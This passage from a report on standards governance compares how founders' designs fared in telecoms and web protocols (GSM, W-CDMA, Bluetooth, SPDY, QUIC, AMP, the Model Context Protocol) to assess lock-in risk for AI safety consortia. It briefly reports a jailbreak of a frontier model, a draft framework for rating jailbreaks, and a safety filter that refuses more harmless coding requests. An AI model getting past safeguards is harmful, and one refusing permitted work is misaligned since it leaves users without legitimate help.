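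OASIS governing board members promise not to assert their patents, which fills part of this gap, but the promise covers specifications the board has approved. A research paper or checklist that never becomes a specification doesn't get the same protection. The gap hardly matters for a list of risks, since nobody needs a patent licence to use one. It could matter for controls and tests, since carrying them out may involve methods that somebody has patented.

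Neither licence requires a founder to share its next version. If Google improved its framework and did not share the improvements with the Coalition, members would have to update the old text themselves.

### Assets that stay with their owner

Companies often need more than a framework's text to use it. The table lists five things that a founder, or a body it controls, could keep for itself. The AI examples are existing or planned arrangements that could create dependence. None is a known case of hold-up, though disputes over fees and accreditation can easily stay private.

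| Asset | What the owner could withdraw or charge for | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted database | Searches, new entries or copies of old ones | The pool of incident reports proposed under SAFE |
| Certification mark | Permission to display it, and renewals | A mark that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could attach to its release tests |
| Auditor accreditation | Training, exams and renewals | The same authority's reported plan to certify auditors |
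| Trademark | Use of a framework's or project's name | OASIS Open's control over which trademarks the Coalition may use |
| Scarce expertise | Engineers' time or paid advice | The technical staff that Anthropic has promised to provide for US government testing |

The host of a shared incident database has leverage over members if they can't take a copy when they leave. Member companies would supply the reports, but confidentiality rules could stop a departing company from keeping those filed by others. Online platforms that share fingerprints of known terrorist images similarly depend on a common database.

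A rival group could copy the whole standard but still could not issue the certification mark that customers ask for. Suppose a supplier earns $500,000 a year from a customer that insists on the mark. The supplier would pay almost that much to keep it, even if the test costs only $20,000 to run. Auditors who had paid for training that is useful only while they remain accredited would be in the same position, and they would probably pass some of any fee increase on to their clients.

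A trademark usually gives the founder less leverage. A fork may need a new name, but American law generally lets a company state truthfully which standard its product follows. Expertise is hard to replace because no licence can transfer it. If the founder moves its engineers to other work, the members' progress will slow, but this is hold-up only if the founder asks for something in return for sending the engineers back.

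### Dependence on a founder's model

In AI, the best-documented kind of dependence is on access to a founder's model. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because attackers could use it too. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. By June, partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

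Project Glasswing resembles a customer programme more than a consortium, because Anthropic decides who gets access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. They would then pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic announced this price at the start, which makes a hold-up seem less likely, although a company planning one might well begin with a free trial.

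Prices have since fallen. A partner that sent the original model a billion tokens and got 100 million back would have paid $37,500. The same number of tokens costs $12,000 at the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the version released in November. The newer model may need more or fewer tokens for the same job, but there is no sign of a price rise aimed at dependent users.

Partners lost access to a model without warning. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of them. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version for general use. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so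 it shut off both models for everyone.

Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic announced the next day that it had restored both models.

This wasn't hold-up, because Anthropic opposed the order and demanded nothing from its partners. The disruption was also limited, because partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days and Anthropic assured customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. But a security team that had spent a year building its work around one model would have lost much more, and an open licence on the project's written advice wouldn't have helped.

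A founder can also change what its model will do. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Companies that had built tools on Fable 5 had to accept the extra refusals or switch models. Companies may also have to accept the founder's data terms. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, though some security customers can keep an existing exemption.

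Dependence on a model could also affect votes on a shared text. Anthropic is drafting a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first if weaker models can already do the same thing. Anthropic said this was true of the jailbreak that led to the government's order, so its draft would probably have rated the incident as minor.

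That may be the right rating, but a partner that disagreed would be arguing with the company that controls its access to the model. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, so depending on Anthropic for access to Mythos evidently didn't stop one partner from looking for embarrassing flaws. But Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with it. A small open-source project that depends on free credits doesn't have that protection.

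## What happened to founders' designs in telecoms standards

A phone works only on a network that follows the same rules, so telecoms companies have to agree on designs even when each wants its own to win. Four of these designs are old enough that we can check who wrote them, what rivals changed, who gained and how long the designs lasted.

### GSM

GSM, the second-generation mobile standard that European operators launched in the early 1990s, had no single founder. European telephone administrations started the project in 1982, and by 1987 they were choosing between a narrowband radio design that Ericsson and other Nordic developers favoured and a wideband one with French and German backing. They chose the narrowband design, with changes that helped win over France and Germany. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) took over the work in 1989.

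*Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) reports that GSM's designers paid a lot of attention to patents, mainly to stop any single owner from blocking the standard. Even so, Bekkers and colleagues counted 140 essential patents in the finished standard, using manufacturers' declarations to ETSI and international patent records. Motorola owned the most, with 27, followed by Nokia with 19.

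Motorola, an American company, had patented its research more aggressively than its European rivals. When European operators asked suppliers to license their patents on generous terms, Motorola refused. It preferred to offer cross-licences, in which two companies let each other use their patents, to a few large manufacturers whose patents it wanted.

A company with patents to trade can lower its licence fees through cross-licensing, but a company without patents can't. Suppose five manufacturers each charge 3 percent of a phone's price for their patents but waive the fee for one another. A newcomer with no patents would owe them 15 percent of its phone's price.

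By 1996, Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel, which had traded patents in this way, together held more than four fifths of the GSM market. Their patents helped, but they were also large companies, and several already supplied Europe's telephone operators. Still, Motorola had gained a strong position even though it didn't start the standard and the radio design came mostly from others.

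GSM's radio design led the industry for about ten years, until third-generation networks began to open in 2001. The core network, which connects calls and tracks each phone's location, lasted longer. The rest of the system connected to it, and Europe's third-generation radio design did too, so operators could install new radio equipment without replacing everything behind it. Ericsson's *Capitulation*, part of the company's official history, describes how this let the GSM industry "migrate naturally to 3G".

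### W-CDMA, cdma2000 and Qualcomm

Third-generation networks had to carry much more data. Ericsson, Nokia and the Japanese company NEC backed W-CDMA, in which many phones share a wide band of frequencies at the same time and the network tells them apart by code. Siemens, Alcatel, Motorola and several other manufacturers wanted TDMA-CDMA, which also gave phones separate time slots.

ETSI weighted votes by member size and required 71 percent to adopt a standard. In a trial vote in December 1997, W-CDMA got 58.5 percent. Six weeks of lobbying followed, and 316 delegates attended the deciding vote in Paris. W-CDMA received 931 votes to 589, according to Ericsson's *Drama at ETSI*. That was 61 percent, about 150 votes short of adoption.

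Ericsson and Nokia had prepared for this by discussing a compromise with Siemens. W-CDMA would take on some features of TDMA-CDMA and get the paired frequencies, where phones send on one band and receive on another. TDMA-CDMA would get the less important unpaired frequencies. The other manufacturers signed too, and ETSI's members adopted the compromise unanimously the next morning.

Ericsson quotes a Swedish magazine that called the outcome "more or less a total victory" for W-CDMA, and adds that no European country had put the TDMA-CDMA part into use. Ericsson was on the winning side, but RCR Wireless News' *ETSI Reaches 3G Consensus* also reported an uneven split, with W-CDMA for wide areas and TDMA-CDMA mainly for slow-moving users indoors.

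ETSI's high voting threshold forced the majority to make an offer, because without one Europe would have had no third-generation standard. If a founder's text had already been in force, the same threshold would have protected it from change.

The operators that would buy the equipment also had votes at ETSI. Most of them supported W-CDMA, although most of the manufacturers opposed it. Some operators voted against manufacturers from their own countries, partly because they wanted to share a standard with Japan.

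The European decision didn't bind the rest of the world. Qualcomm, the American company that had pioneered CDMA in mobile phones, promoted cdma2000, which built on the second-generation CDMA networks already running in the United States. It wanted one CDMA standard that would work with those networks, while Ericsson wanted several standards, according to RCR Wireless News' *Qualcomm, Ericsson Leave Others to Decide Chip Rate*. Qualcomm also claimed patents that W-CDMA needed and, The Independent reported, refused to license them to Ericsson unless Ericsson adapted its design.

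The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets global telecoms standards, asks patent owners to promise free or reasonably priced licences. By February 1999, both companies had refused to make this promise for several of the proposals it was considering (ITU, 1999), so each could obstruct the other's design.

They settled the next month. Qualcomm (1999) announced that both companies would support "a single world CDMA standard with three optional modes". The modes were essentially W-CDMA, cdma2000 and a version that used time slots, and each would work with both European and American core networks. The companies had agreed on one name and left operators to choose the design. After two years of pressure from the US government, ETSI, which had accepted only W-CDMA, moved in April 2000 to accept all the ITU-approved designs (RCR Wireless News, *ETSI to standardize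 all ITU-accepted 3G technologies*, 2000). Phone makers later built handsets that worked with both main designs, an example of the multi-homing that Farrell and Simcoe list among the routes to compatibility.

As part of the settlement, Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network-equipment business, which had lost money since it began, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Qualcomm kept its chip and patent-licensing businesses. Their cross-licence required royalties on CDMA phones that either company sold. Qualcomm also gained the right to sublicense some of Ericsson's patents to its chip customers, who then had less reason to fear a lawsuit from Ericsson.

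Within a year, Qualcomm had sold its phone business as well. In March 2000 it renewed its agreement with Motorola and announced that the financial terms of Motorola's 1990 royalty-bearing licence would stay the same (Qualcomm, 2000). Selling the equipment businesses also strengthened Qualcomm's bargaining position. A company that makes no phones needs few licences from phone makers, so they have less to offer it in place of money.

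W-CDMA attracted far more users than cdma2000, but Qualcomm collected royalties on both. ETSI had written a patent policy in response to the trouble over GSM. *The limits to IPR standardization policies as evidenced by strategic patenting in UMTS* (Bekkers and West, 2009) examines how companies patented under that policy in the third generation. As its title suggests, the policy did not end strategic patenting.

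Companies kept revising W-CDMA through 3GPP, where Leiponen found that well-connected members had more influence. W-CDMA's radio design led for less than a decade. Fourth-generation networks, which started to open in 2009, use OFDMA, a technique that spreads data across many narrow frequencies. An OFDMA design had been one of the four candidates at ETSI in December 1997 but got no votes.

Qualcomm dropped its planned successor to cdma2000 in 2008, two years after buying Flarion, a company with OFDMA patents. Its designs had lost twice, but it still earned a large income from the winning ones, and it reported more than $5 billion in licensing revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Part of that revenue came from continued research and from inventions bought from other companies, not just from the original CDMA patents.

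### 56K modems

At the start of 1997, the fastest ordinary modems received data over a phone line at 33.6 kilobits a second. U.S. Robotics then introduced x2, which received at up to 56 kilobits, and Rockwell and Lucent backed an incompatible design called K56flex. Home users got the higher speed only if their internet provider had equipment for the same design. Otherwise, the connection fell back to the older standard.

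Under Arthur's model, an early lead for either design should have attracted more providers to it. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, found instead that American internet providers were less likely to adopt the design that more of their competitors had adopted. Providers in the same town split more evenly between the two designs than they would have if each had chosen independently.

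Competition between the providers is a plausible explanation. Two providers with the same modems compete for the same customers, mostly on price. If they choose different designs, each has an advantage with the customers whose modems match its own. Network effects can therefore pull users towards a single standard while providers have reasons to choose different ones. The same might happen with AI auditors, who could win more business by specialising in a framework that other auditors neglect.

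The companies took the dispute to the ITU and in February 1998 agreed on a standard called V.90, which drew on both designs. The ITU formally approved it that September. Many customers could upgrade their modems with new software, which made it easier for both sides to give up their own versions.

Greenstein and Rysman's *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, and examines how the market and the ITU negotiations affected each other. The even split probably helped the negotiations, because neither camp had a big enough lead to expect the other to give in. Both were also losing sales because customers were waiting to see which design would win.

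Neither founder got its whole design adopted, and the incompatible versions competed for only about a year. Both camps gained a larger market for faster modems, but that market didn't last long either. The ITU approved an improved standard, V.92, in 2000, and within the decade most Americans who used the internet at home had switched to broadband.

### Bluetooth

Of the four cases, Bluetooth most resembles an AI safety consortium, because one company developed a design and then formed a group around it. In the 1990s, Ericsson began work on a short-range radio that could replace the cables between devices. It brought in Intel and then Nokia, and in 1998 the three companies founded the Bluetooth Special Interest Group with IBM and Toshiba.

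The group had two classes of member. The founders, called promoters, controlled the main decisions about the standard's technical development. Other companies could join as adopters and use the technology without paying royalties, but they had much less say. *Alliance Dynamics in Response to Declining Environmental Munificence* (Rice and Galvin, 2002), which draws on interviews with product managers at all five founders, reports that more than 250 companies joined within three months. By December 1999, the group had more than 1,200 adopters, and the promoters were admitting 3Com, Lucent, Microsoft and Motorola as fellow promoters (Intel, 1999).

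Giving up royalties made commercial sense for the promoters. They faced competing wireless technologies and needed support quickly, according to *Bluetooth towards a cooperative model of technological innovation in mobile telephony*. They expected to earn money later from patents on uses of the standard and from selling more of their main products. Ericsson and Nokia, for instance, could sell phones that connected to more devices. Keil, in *De-facto standardization through alliances*, attributes part of Bluetooth's success to how the companies organised their alliance.

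Ericsson still had to make concessions to its fellow promoters. It owned the Bluetooth name and logo, but some of the others wanted the group to own them. Ericsson's product manager told Rice and Galvin that the company at first found the idea "highly unacceptable", for sentimental as well as political reasons. Ericsson eventually agreed because it feared that the group might otherwise fall apart.

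IBM had never joined an open patent pool before, so it negotiated a different kind of protection: a narrower specification and an escape clause. The clause let IBM review the draft at version 0.9 and then either contribute its patents or leave the group. This protected IBM from giving away more than it intended, but it put other companies at risk. They would have spent heavily on products by then, and a promoter that left could have demanded royalties from them.

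In December 2001, Ericsson and Intel made an exclusive arrangement to share software and hardware designs related to Ericsson's "host stack", the software that lets a device use Bluetooth. Other companies could still use the Bluetooth standard for free, but they had to build or buy their own version of the software. Rice and Galvin saw the arrangement as a logical way to profit from a scarce working product, though at odds with a real commitment to sharing knowledge.

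Ericsson's technical choices did not last as long as the Bluetooth group it started. *Sacrificing uniformity* (Van de Kaa, 2025) lists 14 versions of Bluetooth between 1999 and 2021. Version 3.0, released in 2009, was much faster than earlier ones, but few manufacturers used it because it drained batteries. The next version added a low-energy design that had started at Nokia, which announced it as Wibree in 2006 and then brought it into Bluetooth. A device with only the low-energy radio can't connect to one with only the original.

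Van de Kaa argues that frequent revision helped Bluetooth beat IrDA, an infrared standard that had arrived five years earlier and was initially more than five times as fast. IrDA's developers released only five versions and stopped in 2001. This is a single case, and they may have stopped because IrDA was already losing. Bluetooth may also have won because it doesn't need a clear line of sight, so a headset works with the phone in a pocket.

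The Bluetooth SIG says more than 10 million Bluetooth devices now ship each day. Many of them still contain Ericsson's original design, but along with a design from a rival company.

### Why AI safety guidance may behave differently

The table compares the four cases.

| Standard | Origin of the design | What rivals obtained | Main gains | How long the design led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | Mostly Nordic proposals | Changes to the radio design | Five large manufacturers with patents to trade | About ten years, with the core network lasting longer |
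| W-CDMA | Ericsson, Nokia and Japanese partners | Features of TDMA-CDMA, then equal status for cdma2000 | Ericsson and Nokia from equipment, Qualcomm from royalties and chips | Less than ten years |
| x2 and K56flex | U.S. Robotics; Rockwell and Lucent | A merged standard | Modem makers in both camps | About one year |
| Bluetooth | Ericsson | The brand, patent protections and a low-energy radio | Makers of phones, computers and accessories | About ten years before the low-energy design joined it |

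In mobile telephony, operators had to buy new radio equipment with each generation to get higher speeds, so they could switch to another design at the same time. Patents lasted longer than designs, because an invention could remain useful in a rival's system and a company could use its licensing income to buy into the next system. Rivals usually got something into the standard too, either by merging their ideas with the founder's or by adding their own design as an option. However, these are all famous standards that reached a mass market, so they are weak evidence about groups in which a founder refused to compromise and the others gave up.

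Most AI safety guidance doesn't have to make two machines work together, so a dissatisfied member can leave a consortium far more easily than a phone maker could leave GSM. In this respect, lock-in is probably less of a danger for AI safety consortia than it was in telecoms.

But the need for physical compatibility also forced companies to choose again. A third-generation network could not open until somebody had settled how its radios would work. A safety framework has no such deadline. Developers release new AI models every few months, and a consortium can apply its old headings to each of them without anyone voting on whether they still make sense. A poor framework could therefore last longer than a poor radio design, even though replacing it would cost much less.

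AI safety guidance also lacks large patent revenue. A founder that licenses its guidance for free has no royalties to defend, so it should find it easier than Qualcomm did to accept someone else's design. Its rivals also have less at stake. Telecoms companies sent 316 delegates to Paris because they expected the vote to affect their sales for years, but few companies would send even one engineer to argue about how to divide up a list of AI risks.

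A consortium could set the missing deadline by requiring members to vote every two or three years on whether to keep the text's structure. The role of ETSI's operators would be harder to replace. They bought the equipment, understood it and, together with Ericsson and Nokia, had enough votes to push the other manufacturers into a compromise. AI companies' customers rarely have that much power in the groups that write safety guidance.

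## What happened to single-company designs in web and agent protocols

Telecoms standards mostly came from bargaining among several large companies, but on the web a single company has more than once given an open group a design it already used in its own products. The drafts are public, so anyone can compare the company's original design with the standard that followed. These cases are close to experiments on entrenchment, though nobody can rerun them with a different starting draft.

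### SPDY and HTTP/2

HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request pages from websites. Under HTTP/1.1, the version in use since the 1990s, a connection handles one response at a time, so browsers typically opened about six connections to each site and queued the remaining requests. In November 2009 Google announced SPDY, which sent many requests and responses at once over a single connection (multiplexing) and split them into binary chunks called frames. Google reported that pages loaded up to 55 percent faster in its tests. It could deploy SPDY without anyone else's consent because it owned both a browser and some of the world's busiest websites.

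In 2012 the IETF considered SPDY and two rival proposals, one from Microsoft, and chose SPDY as the starting draft for HTTP/2. The standard came out in May 2015 as RFC 7540 (RFCs are the IETF's numbered publications). HTTP/2 kept SPDY's multiplexed streams and binary framing. Two of the standard's three named authors, Mike Belshe and Roberto Peon, had designed SPDY at Google.

SPDY's header compression was later dropped. Web requests carry headers, including the cookie that keeps a user logged in. SPDY shortened them with DEFLATE, which replaces repeated text with a reference to its earlier appearance. In September 2012, security researchers Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated CRIME, an attack on this compression. The attacker makes the victim's browser send a guess at the cookie along with the real one, then watches the length of the encrypted message. A correct guess repeats more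 of the real cookie, so the message gets shorter. The attacker can guess one digit at a time, so a cookie of 16 hexadecimal digits takes at most 256 guesses.

*HPACK* (Peon and Ruellan, 2015), published as RFC 7541, specified the replacement. HPACK refers back only to complete header values, so an attacker has to guess all 16 digits at once, out of about 18 billion billion possibilities. An IETF security reviewer cited attacks like CRIME as the reason HTTP/2 needed a new compression scheme. Peon still worked at Google and Ruellan worked at Canon, so Google, the founder, helped replace the faulty part of its own design.

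The working group also made one part of Google's design worse by replacing its simple priority scheme with a more complex one. SPDY let a browser give each request one of eight priority levels. HTTP/2 instead used a tree, in which requests could depend on one another and receive weighted shares of the connection. Many servers ignored the tree or handled it badly. The IETF deprecated it in June 2022, when it revised HTTP/2 as RFC 9113, and RFC 9218 introduced a simpler scheme with eight urgency levels.

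Server push, which let a website send files before the browser asked for them, went from SPDY into HTTP/2. But few sites used it, and those that did often sent files the browser already had. Chrome turned it off by default in 2022 and Firefox removed it in 2024. RFC 9113 still describes it, so someone reading only the standard could think it had survived.

HTTP/2 inherited SPDY's most serious weakness. Both run over TCP, the internet's usual method for delivering data in order. When a packet is lost, TCP holds back everything behind it, even data for unrelated requests. One lost packet therefore delays all the traffic on a single connection, rather than the sixth it would delay if the traffic were split across six. The working group couldn't fix this without replacing TCP. By the time Google removed SPDY from Chrome in 2016, Google was already using a replacement for TCP.

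### QUIC

Google started designing that replacement, QUIC, in 2012. It runs over UDP, a simpler delivery method that doesn't wait for lost packets, so QUIC can resend the data for one request while the others continue. Each connection also has its own identifier, which lets a phone switch from Wi-Fi to a mobile network without reconnecting. By 2017 Google estimated that QUIC carried 7 percent of internet traffic.

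Google submitted QUIC to the IETF in 2015, a working group formed in 2016, and the standard, RFC 9000, came out in May 2021. The standard kept all of these ideas but changed nearly everything about how they worked. Google had written its own method for setting up encryption because TLS 1.3, the newest version of the web's standard method, didn't exist yet, and its engineers had always planned to switch to it. The IETF finished TLS 1.3 in August 2018, and RFC 9001 specified how QUIC would use it.

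The working group also redesigned the packet format, which now allows connection identifiers of different lengths and hides packet numbers from anyone watching the network. Telecoms operators objected that so much encryption would stop them measuring delays, so the group added one optional bit that helps them do this. The group separated QUIC from the web traffic Google had built it to carry. The web part became HTTP/3 (RFC 9114) in 2022, and other services, such as the domain name system, can now use QUIC.

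Six years is long even compared with the IETF delays that Simcoe measured. Google lost little by waiting, because its own version kept running between its browser and its servers. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a founder in that position can refuse a better replacement indefinitely. Google instead began moving Chrome users to the IETF version in October 2020, before the standard was final. Switching was easy for Google because it controlled both ends of the connection, and the IETF version could also work with websites that Google didn't run.

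### Accelerated Mobile Pages

Google launched Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP) in October 2015 to make articles load faster on phones. Publishers wrote a second version of each article in a restricted form of HTML and used AMP's script library in place of most of their own code. Google then served copies from its own computers. From February 2016, its mobile search results showed AMP articles in a prominent "Top Stories" carousel that was generally closed to other pages. A news site could refuse to use AMP, but it would lose readers to sites that used it.

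In January 2018 a group of web developers published an open letter asking Google to give the same placement to any page that met objective speed criteria. Google set up a steering committee with members from other companies later that year, and in October 2019 AMP moved to the OpenJS Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. These changes gave outsiders a say over AMP's code but not over Google's search results, where Google kept the placement rule for almost two more years.

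Google dropped the AMP placement requirement in 2021, as part of a search update that judged pages on speed and other measures, which was close to what the developers had asked for. Later that year, Twitter stopped sending readers to AMP pages, and some publishers, including the trade site Search Engine Land, turned AMP off. Publishers had had other reasons to leave since 2016, such as the work of maintaining two versions of every page, but the placement requirement didn't change until 2021.

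AMP had spread mostly because of Google's market power, since a publisher gained little from other publishers using it. The foundation's neutral rules covered the specification and the code, but Google still controlled what made AMP hard to leave.

### How browser makers displaced XHTML 2

XHTML 2 came from a formal body rather than a single founder, but it is the best-known case of members breaking away and prevailing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first draft in 2002. It was meant to be a cleaner successor to HTML, and it deliberately broke compatibility with existing pages. Its strict syntax rules meant that one mistyped tag could stop a whole page from displaying.

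At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending the existing HTML. The participants voted against the proposal, 14 to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group, the WHATWG. Its draft described how browsers actually handled badly written pages and added features that developers wanted, such as video.

In 2007, the W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as the starting point for its own work, and in 2009 it announced the end of XHTML 2. It published HTML5 as a finished standard in October 2014. The two groups kept separate versions until 2019, when the W3C agreed to treat the WHATWG's version as the only one.

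The browser makers won because only they could implement the specification that the W3C's members had voted for. A website owner who disliked XHTML 2 couldn't have overridden that vote. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now make up the WHATWG's steering group, so the companies that escaped the W3C's control have become the gatekeepers of the WHATWG.

### How outsiders changed the Model Context Protocol

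Anthropic's first version of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, worked best when the AI application and the tool it called were on the same computer. Companies soon wanted to offer tools over the internet, but the original design required servers to keep a connection open for each client and provided no way to resume a connection that broke.

In March 2025, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, proposed a new transport, or way of carrying messages. *Replace HTTP+SSE with new "Streamable HTTP" transport* (jspahrsummers, 2025) credits engineers at Shopify and Pydantic, along with Cloudflare and others, for their feedback. In the first draft, the client chose the identifier for each session. A commenter objected that this looked insecure and suggested that the server issue it. The final version, merged a week after the proposal opened, adopted that change. The core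 team turned down another popular idea, a two-way connection called WebSocket, partly because each extra transport would make it harder for clients and servers to work together. One developer later called the team's technical reasons incorrect or misleading.

Sessions caused trouble as traffic grew. A large service spreads requests over many machines, and whichever machine receives a request needs the session's history. With ten machines and random routing, nine out of ten follow-up requests reach a machine without it. Operators had to tie each client to one machine or share session data across all of them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless* reports that a single use of a tool at Hugging Face could generate more than 100 protocol messages, and describes how engineers from Hugging Face and Google Cloud led the effort to fix this.

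*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed removing the opening exchange that identified client and server to each other. Kurtis Van Gent of Google Cloud sponsored the proposal. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions too, because clients still had no common definition of a session after more than a year. Both changes are in the specification of 28 July 2026. Each request now contains everything a server needs to handle it. If a shopping tool has to keep track of a basket, for example, it gives the AI model a basket number to include in later requests.

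The Model Context Protocol's maintainers called this revision the largest since launch and warned of breaking changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's software had close to half a billion downloads a month by then (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the change put a lot of working software at risk of breaking. Version negotiation helped ease the change. A server that doesn't support the requested version replies with a list of those it does, and the client tries again.

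Outsiders had even more influence over authorisation, the rules for deciding which programs may use a tool. The protocol relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another without sharing a password. In OAuth, one server issues access tokens and another accepts them, but the March 2025 specification in effect required each tool provider to do both jobs. *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) proposed separating the two jobs. Parecki is director of identity standards at Okta, which sells login services. Den Delimarsky, then at Microsoft, worked on a similar proposal with two of the company's divisions (*Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, den.dev).

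The June 2025 specification included Parecki's changes. Both men had a good argument, since most developers aren't security experts and shouldn't have to build a login system. Their employers also stood to gain, because the new design steers developers towards identity services like those Okta and Microsoft sell.

Parecki also criticised automatic registration, in which programs registered themselves with a login service, because it left no record of who had made them. He suggested identifying each program by a web address that its developer controls. The November 2025 specification added this method, which Parecki (2025) had worked on with the maintainers, and the July 2026 specification deprecated automatic registration. A web address gives users some assurance about a program's origin, but criminals can also register web addresses.

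The July specification also deprecated three of Anthropic's original features. One let a server use the client's AI model, another told the server which folders it could access, and the third handled logs. All three will keep working for at least a year. The specification keeps the basic division between clients and servers, the message format (an older standard called JSON-RPC), and the idea that servers offer tools, data and prompts.

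### Who controls the Model Context Protocol now

Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to MCP's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*. A board seat, which costs $350,000 a year, therefore carries no vote on the specification.

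Two lead maintainers have the final say over the Model Context Protocol, and both work at Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-invented the protocol. Delimarsky was one of the outsiders who did most to change Anthropic's design, and later moved from Microsoft to Anthropic and became a lead maintainer in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

Either of the Model Context Protocol's two lead maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Under the project's rules on maintainers' roles, a lead maintainer can also appoint or remove core maintainers alone. Lead maintainers serve for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor. There are six other core maintainers, including Van Gent and an engineer from Amazon. Only a lead maintainer can propose amending the governance rules, and an amendment needs six of the eight votes and the approval of the Linux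 Foundation entity that houses the project, according to the Model Context Protocol governance page.

These powers belong to people rather than to their employer, so Anthropic would lose its control if both men left for other companies. The rules also expect lead maintainers to explain their reasoning in public. On paper, Anthropic still has more control than Google, a founder of the Coalition for Secure AI, has there, because Google has no veto. Even so, outsiders have rewritten much of the protocol in two years. The lead maintainers probably had little reason to resist, since Anthropic benefits when more companies offer tools that its models can use. The powers would matter more if a proposal helped everyone except Anthropic, but none of the changes to transport or authorisation did that.

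The maintainers also influence which ideas are considered. In August 2026 they published five priority areas, including agent identity and better handling of tool results. Proposals in these areas get faster review and have the best chance of acceptance, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap announcement. Other proposals may wait without anyone voting against them. Outside groups can still publish advice about the protocol, as the Coalition for Secure AI has done on security.

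The Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules a new specification for every March and September from 2027. The next one is due on 30 March, and any proposal that isn't ready will move to a later release. Regular revisions helped plastic conduit get into the electrical code after it was first rejected. They could also help rejected MCP proposals, if the maintainers are willing to reconsider them.

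### Which choices last

| Design | Founder's choices that lasted | Choices that changed | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDY | Multiplexed streams and binary framing | Header compression, then server push | A public attack, then low use |
| QUIC | Independent streams over UDP, with encryption | Encryption setup and packet format | A new encryption standard and wider uses |
| AMP | Restricted HTML, for publishers that stayed | Steering by Google alone | Outside criticism |
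| Model Context Protocol | Clients, servers, tools and message format | Transport, sessions and authorisation | Heavy traffic and security objections |

In all four cases the founder's central idea lasted, while outsiders changed the mechanisms around it or, with AMP, the way the project was run. Selection explains some of this. The IETF chose SPDY because it wanted multiplexing, so it had little reason to remove that feature, and a choice that survives because the group wanted it isn't locked in. TCP is a better candidate for lock-in, since HTTP/2 kept it despite a known weakness, but Google didn't invent TCP and did more than anyone to move away from it.

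The parts that changed had mostly failed in ways that engineers could demonstrate. After the CRIME attack, nobody could seriously defend SPDY's compression, and Hugging Face could count the wasted messages. These failures also hurt companies whose engineers were helping to design the protocols. Security researchers could similarly break a control in an AI safety framework, making it hard for the founder to defend. But a category missing from the framework's list of risks would be much harder to demonstrate, because the omission doesn't cause a crash or a slowdown.

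Old and new versions of software can also run side by side, so the group doesn't have to persuade everyone to switch on the same day. Old and new safety guidance can coexist too, as long as auditors and customers accept both.

AMP is the most worrying precedent for a safety consortium. A founder that runs a large cloud service could require its suppliers to follow its framework, or give products that follow it better placement in its marketplace. Even if the consortium then rewrote the whole text, the founder would still decide which version its suppliers had to follow.

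## How earlier security consortia carried one company's view of the threat

A mistaken threat model may be harder to notice than a protocol that drops connections, because the threat model also determines what evidence people collect. Suppose a consortium assumes that attackers come from outside a company, and its incident form lists three causes: malicious software, stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Members report 100 incidents in a year, of which dishonest employees caused 20. Investigators file 15 of those under stolen passwords, because the employees had used colleagues' logins, and the other 5 under "other". The yearly summary then doesn't show that employees caused a fifth of the incidents.

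Audits reinforce the assumption that threats come from outside. Auditors check the controls on their list, so companies spend their security budgets on those controls, and a company that also monitors its own staff gets no credit for it. After a few years, the consortium has good data on outside attackers and almost none on employees. A member who proposes a section on employees then has little evidence to support it, so the proposal can fail even if the founder doesn't oppose it.

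In payment cards and online extremism, companies have shared a view of the threat for long enough to see what happened to that view.

### Visa's rules become everyone's

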